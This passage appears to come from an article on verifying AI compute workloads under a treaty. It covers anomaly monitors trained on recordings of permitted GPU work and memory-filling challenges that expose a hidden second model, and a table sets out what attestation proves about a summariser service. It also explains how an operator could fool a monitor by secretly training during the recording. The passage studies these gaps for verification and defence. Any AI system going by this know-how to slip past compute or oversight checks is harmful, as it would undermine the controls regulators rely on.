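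The monitor learns what is normal from a recording of the permitted work, so that recording must be honest. If the recording leaves out idling, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when the GPU is idle, and the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any alarms on declared work that would reveal the problem.

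Even a perfect sensor of this kind couldn't show whether a copy of the summariser was running with tools and memory. Kimpson's monitor distinguishes training from inference, and such a copy also runs inference. The regulator would have to combine the sensor with network taps or reruns to find out what the inference was for.

A machine that its owner describes as idle could also be holding a second model. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined a remedy that uses memory challenges or cryptographic proofs that the machine has erased its memory. In one such test, the verifier fills nearly all the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A GPU with 183 GB of memory that must hold 180 GB of random data has no room for even the 35 GB model. The verifier has to know how much memory the machine really has, and the machine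 can't do useful work during the test.

According to the workshop's summary, attestations from inside an adversary's own data centre are probably not enough against a state, and outside measurements should resist some kinds of manipulation better. The summary recommends combining methods with different weaknesses. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that none of this is ready yet. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres start up again.

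### The verdict on the summariser's four claims

The table gives the result for a clinic whose 14 checks have all passed. Every row assumes the chips are genuine and nobody has attacked them. "Shown" means the reported hashes and the standard software that checks them are enough to establish the claim. "Shown on stated assumptions" means the claim also depends on the conditions in the third column.

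| Claim | Verdict | Stated assumptions | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service computes every summary with the published 140 GB of weights | Shown for the file on the machine's verified disk. Shown on stated assumptions for the clinic's summaries | The engine loads no other weights, and nothing changes them in GPU memory | That the summaries are accurate, or that other customers get the same model |
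| Nothing derived from the document or summary remains after the reply | Shown on stated assumptions | The engine never exposes old cache data, no log or disk keeps text, and nobody can decrypt recorded network traffic | That the caller keeps no copy and never sends one back |
| The service returns the output as text and does nothing else with it | Shown on stated assumptions | Reviewers found all the code that handles the output, and no attacker can exploit a bug in it | That the caller's software won't carry out commands in the text |
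| The machine never opens a connection itself | Shown on stated assumptions | The firewall covers every channel to the host, and no program can change its rules | That the caller's software won't open one, or that a copy of the model elsewhere is offline |
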